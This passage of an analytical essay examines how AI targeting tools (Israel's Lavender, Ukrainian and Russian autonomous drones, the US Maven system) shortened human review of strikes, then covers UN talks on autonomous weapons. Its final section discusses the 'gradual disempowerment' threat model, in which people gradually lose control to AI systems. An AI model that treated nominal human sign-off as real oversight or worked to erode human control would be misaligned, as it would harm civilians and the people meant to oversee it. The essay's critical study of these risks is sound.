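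The clearest pre-war timing is for attacks on high-rise blocks. A source who had worked on these attacks said emptying a tower took two to three hours, as officers telephoned residents, fired warning missiles and watched by drone as people left. +972 Magazine found at least two cases after 7 October in which aircraft brought down whole residential blocks without warning. Omer Tishler, the air force's chief of staff, said it no longer fired small warning strikes at roofs "where there is an enemy". The military said it still gave individual warnings when circumstances allowed. The evacuation procedure checks whether people are inside a building, but not whether the building is a lawful target.

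### Ukraine before 2022, and Maven since 2017

Ukraine has no clean peacetime baseline because it had been fighting in Donbas since 2014. Drones there mainly found targets for artillery, and according to Cooper, Russian guns could already hit a position within fifteen minutes of its discovery. Neither army is known to have recorded how much of that time its soldiers spent checking what they had seen.

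The decision gap, the time between the pilot's last chance to change his mind and impact, is easier to reconstruct. With an ordinary FPV drone, it is two or three seconds because of the delay in the video link. NORDA Dynamics claims a lock range of 400 to 2,000 m. If jamming cuts the link just after a lock at that range, the gap grows to between 16 and 80 seconds for a drone flying at 25 m/s.

The American programme has a longer peacetime record. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because its drones filmed more than its analysts could watch, and some footage went unreviewed. The main product, the Maven Smart System, gathers data from satellites, drones and other sources on one map, and is now built around software from the US company Palantir. AI marks possible targets, and a person can select one, compare the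 available aircraft or weapons, which an algorithm ranks, and order the strike from the same screen.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had relied on more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues describe this as cutting the time needed by a factor of 100. But the assessment that CSIS quotes concerns the number of staff, which also fell by a factor of about 100, so the saving may be in labour rather than time.

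Much of the saved labour was clerical. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. On that split, software could cut a ten-hour job to 18 minutes without removing any analysis. Savings in clerical work alone still wouldn't fully explain the exercise. Three percent of 2,000 people's time is the full-time work of 60, and a cell of 20 could do at most a third as much analysis. Cukor was speaking generally, and many of the 2,000 were probably not analysts, so this is only a rough indication that some human judgement was cut too.

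### The cases by date

The next table puts the cases side by side. The rows use different measures, so each "after" can be compared only with the "before" in its own row.

| Case and measure | Before | After | Time taken | Source quality | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender: checking time for a suspected junior militant | A "complex and lengthy" process for senior men, with junior men's homes not regularly targeted (before October 2023) | About 20 seconds (late October 2023) | About two weeks | Weak to moderate: one officer's estimate, in a report based on six. The IDF says an analyst independently examines every target | Partial: mass strikes on junior men at home had ended by April 2024 |
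| Lavender: human-derived sources required for each name | Two (before October 2023) | One, and at times none (from October 2023) | Days | Moderate: anonymous sources with direct knowledge, interviewed by the Post. The IDF's denial applies here too | None reported |
| High-rise blocks: coverage by an evacuation check | Required for every block (until 2021 at least) | At least two residential blocks hit without warning (October 2023) | Days to weeks | Moderate: former officers and residents. The IDF says it warned people when it could | None reported |
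| Ukrainian FPV drones: decision gap under jamming | 2–3 seconds, with the drone usually crashing if the link failed (2022–2023) | 16–80 seconds after a lock (2024–2025) | About two years | Moderate for the distances, which come from makers and some tests. The speed is assumed | Available: fibre-optic drones keep the pilot in control |
| Russian Molniya at Zaporizhzhia: decision gap | A few seconds with a pilot (earlier models) | At least ten minutes, if it had no link (July 2026) | About three years from Russia's first machine-vision drones | Weak: Ukrainian forensics that no outsider has checked | None reported |
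| US targeting cell: staff, as a rough proxy for checking time | More than 2,000 (2003) | About 20 (2023–2024) | Six to seven years from Maven's start | Moderate: an assessment of exercises, with no review times | None reported |

The dates suggest that human review declined within weeks where an order was enough to reduce it, and over years where engineers first had to make the technology work. In Gaza, the army reportedly let officers adopt Lavender's lists once it was satisfied with a sample check. In Ukraine in 2022, an order would not have been enough, because drone cameras could not yet recognise a tank from 500 m.

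But the contrast depends on the starting date. The order took effect quickly because the software already existed. The Post dates Lavender's development to 2020, and a similar system that rates people was first used in the May 2021 war. Counted from 2020, it took more than three years to reach the 20-second check, about as long as Russia took to go from the first machine-vision Lancets in 2023 to the Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia.

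Abraham's sources also disagree about the timing. They put the general approval about two weeks into the war. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Another said everyone Lavender had marked went into the home-tracking programs some weeks later, after Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. The officers may have served in different units or remembered the dates differently. If E.'s account is right for the whole army, the bombing of junior militants was almost over when the approval came, and the 20-second check would explain far fewer deaths than most retellings assume.

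Mature technology alone hasn't ended human review. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, models trained on its data can let a drone find a target in an assigned area and act on it, but Kyiv still says a person must make the decision to strike. If crews follow that rule, Ukraine is not using all the autonomy its software allows. An army seems able to drop only the checks its technology makes unnecessary, and when it does so depends on its orders.

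An order should also be quicker to reverse than a change in hardware. The tighter bombing limits of November 2023 showed that an order can be withdrawn in a day, while a guidance module stays on the drone. The end of Lavender's mass use partly fits this, but the reasons Abraham's sources gave had little to do with checking. They mentioned American pressure, the number of homes already destroyed, the displacement of almost the whole population and, in E.'s account, a shortage of bombs. The military stopped attacking most of the people it had barely checked, but none of the sources said that officers began to spend longer on each name.

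### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States had no shortage of soldiers when it began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Maven had been in development for nearly nine years. According to CSIS, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, below Israel's 429 a day in the first five weeks in Gaza. Al-Monitor (2026) reported a CSIS estimate that the US daily rate had settled at 300 to 500 after three weeks.

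A high strike rate doesn't prove that review was short, because analysts can check a thousand targets over a year and aircraft can then strike them in a day. Much of Israel's first wave in 2023 came from an existing stock of targets. The relevant measure is how long people spent on each target when they prepared it.

According to an opinion article on Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that targeting 1,000 sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. With a 40-hour week, the 2003 figure is 52 to 104 hours of work per site. One person working 12 hours a day for two weeks would have about ten minutes per site. Sankar's company sells the system, and his comparison covers all the labour of preparing a target, not just reviewing it. Other people may also have reviewed that person's work.

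The same article cites a Washington Post report that language models had raised Maven's capacity from under 100 targets a day to 5,000. Checking each of those for ten minutes would take about 833 hours, which 70 people could cover in 12-hour shifts. The US military could easily find 70 analysts. If reviews in Iran took less than ten minutes, a lack of people is unlikely to be the reason.

It is unknown whether human review became shorter. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, but that again measures the whole process, not the review alone. CSIS asserts that the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but supports this with a description of the software and gives no review times or error rates. Critics have little more evidence. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine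 goes into hyperdrive* reports experts' worry that oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes a risk that routine use will sacrifice human consideration for speed. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed.

On the first day, a bomb hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. According to media reports, the building had once been part of a military complex. If the strike relied on outdated information about the building, a reviewer would have needed a recent picture or report to notice the change, and another half an hour with the same file might not have helped.

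### What nobody has measured

No army is known to have published checking times for the same kind of target before and after it introduced software. For Israel, there is no figure for how long the old approval process took, so even complete records of the 20-second checks couldn't show how much review time fell. For the United States, there are figures for staff and strikes but none for minutes of review. What each check covered is even less well documented, because an officer who listens for a male voice and one who reads the intercepts would both record the target as checked.

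How much protection the lost minutes gave is also unknown. To find out, an army would need to compare how many wrong targets its reviewers rejected under the old procedure with how many they reject now. If analysts in 2014 rejected one target in a hundred as wrong, shortening their review removed less protection than if they rejected one in five. The answer is probably different for buildings than for people.

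For drones, there is no figure for how often something changes during the decision gap. Ukrainian units already film their hits to earn points, so an analyst could count how many of a few thousand videos show a person or another vehicle arriving between the lock and the explosion. The videos leave out most of the misses, but the count would at least show whether 20 or 80 seconds without control is usually harmless on an emptied stretch of front, and how much more dangerous it is near a town.

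## The argument that war speeds delegation to machines

Many observers conclude from these wars that armies under fire hand tasks to machines sooner than they would in peacetime. McAuliffe, for example, fears that the needs of the battlefield will push aside human judgements about civilian deaths and proportionate force. The conclusion rests on six premises:

1. War makes delay and lost control costly.
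2. As the rest of an attack gets faster, the person becomes the bottleneck.
3. No cheaper remedy keeps the person in place.
4. The checks that slow an army in peacetime weaken.
5. Once an enemy delegates a task, an army has to do the same or fall behind.
6. Armies don't hand delegated tasks back to people.

War could speed up delegation even if armies reversed it afterwards. The larger fear is that delegation will spread to other armies and last. That fear depends on the premises that armies will match an enemy's delegation and that they will never hand tasks back to people.

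### The cost of delay and the time a decision takes

In Ukraine, losing control of a drone exposes its crew to more danger. Russian jamming brought down 31 percent of the drones in the sorties that Jajcay counted, and after each loss a crew within range of Russian weapons had to try again.

Jamming hardly mattered in Gaza, so any harm from delay must have had another source. Slow approval might have led to deaths in the first days, when Hamas fighters were still inside Israel and commanders feared an invasion from Lebanon. That reason is much weaker for a suspected junior militant whom the air force bombed at home. If he came home most nights, an officer could usually have taken another hour to check and ordered the strike for the next night. A defender of the short check could fairly answer that families kept moving and that Israeli troops might soon meet the man in combat. But constant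 moving also makes a hasty identification more likely to be out of date.

People do slow down an attack, but the decision itself often takes them little time. Ukraine verified 200,218 drone hits in June 2026, or about 6,700 a day. If someone spent 30 seconds confirming each target, the work would take 56 hours a day, or seven people working eight-hour shifts. If each hit took five attempts, it would take 35 people. A real system would need many more, because someone has to be watching at the right moment and the software would also flag objects that should not be attacked. Even so, confirming targets would take little labour for an army of Ukraine's size. Working radio links and pilots who can fly the last stretch are scarce. Terminal guidance eases both shortages and still leaves the choice of target to a person.

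The same distinction applies to Gaza, where people were a bottleneck for the old procedure but not for every check longer than 20 seconds.

### Remedies that keep a person, and the checks of peacetime

Fibre-optic drones gave Ukraine a way around jamming that kept the pilot in control. But a cable can't reach a convoy 200 km away, so the claim that only autonomy will work is more convincing at long range. In Gaza, the obvious alternative was to strike fewer people at home and check each of them properly. This would not have required more money, but commanders wanted more strikes.

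Peacetime checks have weakened most clearly in Gaza, where the first order loosening the limits on civilian harm came within hours of the Hamas attack. Ukraine has formally kept the human check. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the defence ministry's rules still prohibit fully autonomous operation, but also that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for AI-driven autonomous weapons. If both statements are right, that check depends on ministry rules that a minister could probably change without much public debate.

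Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, doubts that a required human check protects anyone. He told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators face constant pressure to defer to a fast, authoritative machine. In his example, everyone is happy if the operator correctly agrees with the AI, but correctly disagreeing with it changes nothing in the end.

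The example describes the operator's incentives more accurately than the result. An operator who stops a strike on a farmer's van saves the farmer, even though she earns no points and her unit has no hit to film. The West Point cadets could compare the machine's advice with a picture, and they seldom followed wrong advice. Hoskins is probably right about reviewers who have little time and little freedom to refuse, as Lavender's reviewers reportedly had.

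### Azhnyuk's case for delegating, and the case against

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia used AI to make decisions in attack and Ukraine refused to use it in defence. He argued that such systems decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes, hours and sometimes days. He added that a defeated Ukraine would have no way to argue about the ethics of AI.

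Azhnyuk sells guided drones, and he exaggerates their effect when he says that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective". He reported a fourfold improvement in hit rates from one brigade. His point about survival is more serious. Hoskins, who has doubts about human review, also thinks that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it has, and that this will always conflict to some extent with international law.

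A faster decision helps more when the rest of the attack is short. An FPV drone flying at 100 km/h needs three minutes to cover 5 km. If the pilot spends ten seconds choosing a target, removing the choice shortens the attack from 190 to 180 seconds, or about 5 percent. But an interceptor that meets an incoming drone head-on has about 14 seconds to close the last 2 km, and a ten-second decision would use most of that time. A hundred attacking drones would also overwhelm one operator even if each flew slowly.

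Azhnyuk's argument is therefore strong for air defence but weak for an attack on a house or a parked truck. His phrase "defensive scenario" could mean only air defence or anything a country does while defending itself. An army can accept the argument for interceptors without accepting it for drones that hunt people.

Ukraine's record partly supports the claim that when one side delegates to machines, its enemy must do the same. Russia put machine vision on the Lancet in 2023, and within months Ukrainian officials promised an equivalent. But Ukraine also copied Russia's fibre-optic drones, which a person steers, so competition pushes armies to copy whatever works, whether or not it keeps a person in control. An army can also delegate quickly without a rival to match. No one has reported that Hamas has anything like Israel's Lavender, yet human review appears to have thinned faster in Gaza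 than in Ukraine.

Lawyers and campaigners object that an army's duty to spare civilians doesn't lapse when its enemy ignores that duty. Andersin's demand that commanders take enough time to check an algorithm's targets therefore applies even to an army fighting for survival. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, warns that people can't easily predict or limit the effects of autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). An operator may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told UNITED24 Media that there is an obvious need for clarity. The article calls the current meaning of "autonomous" ambiguous.

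The UN human rights office has warned that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could find them increasingly easy to obtain, Anews reports. The cheap, widely available parts in the Russian Molniya suggest that this is realistic. An army that gains an advantage from such parts may not keep it for long.

Azhnyuk's reasoning could also support a treaty. He says that Ukraine would lose if only Russia delegated to machines, so a ban that both armies obeyed would remove that danger. Compliance would be hard to check, because inspectors, like the people who took apart the V2U, couldn't tell from the parts what the software does. A software update could also turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one overnight. Anyone who doubts that Russia would obey the ban has good reason to side with Azhnyuk.

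### Handing a task back

Armies in both wars have taken some tasks back from machines, or at least changed how they use the machines. The mass bombing of junior militants from Lavender's lists had ended by April 2024. Ukrainian units that tried AI-guided drones in March 2024 had lost interest by June, according to the head of a rival company.

The reported test near Bakhmut may be another example. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the manufacturer who described it, said that the drones had no connection to an operator and that "everything it sees will be killed". According to UNITED24 Media, operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Although the test had worked by the attackers' standards, the ministry's rules still prohibited such attacks two years later, and nobody has reported that Ukraine repeated this one on a large scale.

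In these cases the armies gave up a practice but kept the tools. Lavender still exists, so an officer would need a new order, but not years of development, to use it the same way in another war. Ukrainian companies kept improving their guidance modules after the failures of 2024, and pilots came back to them. In October 2026, LB.ua published an interview with Maksym Savanevskyi, the communications director of The Fourth Law, under a headline saying that it is already impossible to stop the development. That may be true of the technology, though not necessarily of the rules for using it. The premise can't be properly tested until the fighting is over, because it concerns what armies do with these tools afterward.

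### Limits that come from the fighting itself

Commanders have selfish reasons to keep a person choosing targets. Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed tanks, and according to Bondar, nobody has worked out how to make a drone tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one. A drone that attacks any tank near the front may therefore hit a tank from its own side.

The risk of friendly fire shrinks with distance from the front. A hundred kilometres behind Russian lines there are few Ukrainian vehicles to hit by mistake, so an army worried about friendly fire has a reason to let drones search for targets by themselves there, even though many more civilians are present. The trials in Crimea that Fedorov described fit this pattern. In Gaza the bombing began almost three weeks before the main ground invasion, so friendly fire was hardly a restraint in the period when review reportedly thinned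 most.

Unreliable target recognition has also restrained armies, but only when the errors hurt the user. A pilot whose drone locks onto a puddle wastes it and will complain about the product. If a program wrongly marks a civilian and an aircraft kills him at home, the strike still looks like a success because the bomb hit the house. Complaints from the front can therefore lead armies to drop software that misses, but they do little about software that picks the wrong person. The restraint also weakens as products improve, as Ukrainian guidance modules did between 2025 and 2026.

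Allies can slow the delegation of decisions to machines or speed it up. Abraham's sources named American pressure among the reasons that the bombing of junior militants ended. Ukraine depends on Western money and weapons, so its promise that a person decides on every strike has diplomatic value, though no source shows that allies demanded it. Britain has signed up for access to the data Ukraine uses to train its recognition software, and an ally that wants the technology for its own forces may not press hard for limits on it.

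Together, these limits have probably mattered. By November 2026, after more than four years of full-scale war, even activists who oppose drones that choose and strike targets independently were saying that these had been used only selectively and not rolled out widely, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### The UN talks and the four governments

Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a rule that all the others want.

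No state can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly, so its votes show where governments stand. Its resolutions aren't binding, and those of 2023 to 2025 didn't open treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch lists the states that opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained. Its *Killer Robots* (2024) covers the second vote, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* covers the third.

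| Vote on autonomous weapons | For, against, abstaining | Russia | Israel | United States | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152, 4, 11 | Against | Abstained | For or absent | For or absent |
| December 2024 | 166, 3, 15 | Against | Abstained | For or absent | Abstained |
| December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Against | Against | Against | For or absent |

By 2024, the United States was already vigorously opposing any mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that Russia explained its 2023 vote by saying the resolution undermined the expert group working under the 1980 convention.

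That expert group agreed on a text in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group didn't settle whether the eventual rules would be binding. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

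The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, and around 100 countries wanted a binding treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Russia had defended this forum against the General Assembly three years earlier. Ukraine was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua, citing a Guardian report.

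The conference agreed early on 21 November, after a night of bargaining, to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group will recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted far more by the end of 2026, and the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

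Campaigners have pointed to a way around the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of at least 65 parties agree, the UN has to convene a negotiating conference open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Around 100 supporters should be enough if most are parties to the convention. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and those whose armies use the most autonomy could stay out.

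The talks are therefore good evidence that outside restraint is weak and slow, but weaker evidence that war itself turns governments against restraint. Ukraine, which has the strongest claim to need autonomous weapons for survival, was willing to accept rules by 2026. It may have risked little by doing so, since it could expect Russia to block any binding text. The United States moved to open opposition in late 2025, before its war with Iran began. Governments that want to develop weapons without limits seem to resist rules whether or not they are fighting for survival.

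A treaty that used the usual definition of an autonomous weapon would also miss much of the automation in these wars, because it would probably not cover terminal guidance or target lists.

### Wars chosen because autonomy was visible in them

Researchers study Ukraine and Gaza because armies there visibly used this software, so these wars are a poor sample for deciding whether war causes delegation. Nobody has published the actual figures, but suppose that 40 armies had access to similar software, ten at war and 30 at peace, and that two of the ten and six of the 30 delegated heavily. The rate would be 20 percent in both groups, so war would have made no difference. Someone who studied only the two heavy delegators at war would still see war and heavy delegation together in both cases.

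War also exposes delegation that would have stayed hidden in peacetime. Investigators know about the V2U because it fell on Ukraine, and about Lavender because soldiers who had used it to kill people talked about it. An army at peace can reduce a review to a single click without leaving wreckage or troubled witnesses, so the published record probably undercounts peacetime delegation, though it does include Israel's Harpy and the US Army's much smaller targeting cell.

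A simple comparison of Ukraine before and after 2022 also overstates the war's effect. Small processors became cheaper and recognition software improved for everyone in those years, so some of the change would have happened without the war.

A fairer study would begin with every army that could have bought the technology in, say, 2020, before anyone knew which would use it. For each army, researchers would record when software took over each of the six steps of an attack and how much human checking remained. They could then compare changes in the armies that went to war with changes over the same years in those that didn't. Sudan would belong in the study. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, lists it with Ukraine and the Middle East as a place where weapons with autonomous functions have raised concern, but it has had far less attention.

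Comparisons within one war would also help. If Ukrainian brigades in heavily jammed sectors adopted autonomous guidance much earlier than brigades facing equally heavy fighting with little jamming, then jamming would explain more than war in general. It would then be risky to generalise from Ukraine to a war in which radio links work. Israel loosened its limits on civilian harm less in its May 2021 war than after the 2023 attack, so the shock of that attack and the orders that followed probably mattered more than war alone.

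### From narrow recognisers to a gradual loss of control

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control over AI gradually, without any machine rebelling. Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does that work more cheaply, people lose the influence that came from being needed. Elections and other formal controls may survive but have less effect, and any company or country that holds back from using AI would fall behind its competitors. The researchers argue that losses in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them.

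Armies are a fairly direct case of that dependence. A government that needs hundreds of thousands of soldiers has to keep their consent, and they can refuse an order to fire on civilians. If Ukraine succeeds in replacing soldiers with machines in direct combat, it will save many lives. The same machines would also let a government fight with fewer people who might refuse orders, which is a greater worry in a dictatorship than in Ukraine.

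The drones have no aims of their own. Azhnyuk told NPR that his software is very different from the AI in data centres and called his drones "just sort of calculators", no more likely to rise up than a warehouse full of artillery shells. He is right about drones like his, which follow an object in a picture and steer towards it. However, he also said it wasn't unthinkable that drones would one day decide for themselves what to designate as a target. More general models are already used in offices behind the front. Israel's military uses commercial language models, and Ukraine has added a chatbot to Delta.

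Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on machines wanting anything, so the narrowness of the drones doesn't refute it. The arrangements around the software are more likely to carry over from these wars than the software itself. One is nominal approval, which B. described when he said he added nothing by signing off on names. An organisation that can record a 20-second look as a human decision can do the same with the output of a far more capable system. Another is infrastructure. Ukraine's cameras, shared maps and millions of labelled images will remain useful for training later software. The habit of deferring to a machine may also carry over, though there is less evidence for that. None of the experiments on automation bias followed soldiers into later jobs to see whether they checked machines less.

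People who hold human decisions responsible, as Goodfriend's interviewees did, have good grounds to find the inference weak. On this view, the software extended the power of those in charge, which is close to the opposite of humanity losing control. When the Israeli military began requiring higher-level approval for certain strikes in the summer of 2026, those strikes became much rarer, which it could not have achieved if it had lost control of its machines.

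*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also separates the two dangers. It classes autonomous weapons as misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, and the gradual undermining of human agency as a systemic risk, which no single actor intends. But it adds that most real risks combine several causes and that competitive pressure makes all of them worse. Gaza fits misuse better if the worst accounts are true, while Ukraine's steady adoption of guidance under Russian pressure looks more like a systemic risk.

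The fear would be better supported if a commander ordered a return to careful human review and found that the army could no longer do it. There are small signs of how that might happen. Unit 8200 already employed fewer Arabic specialists than before. If Ukraine stopped training pilots to fly by hand because the automatic functions are much quicker to learn, an order to return to manual flying would take months to carry out.
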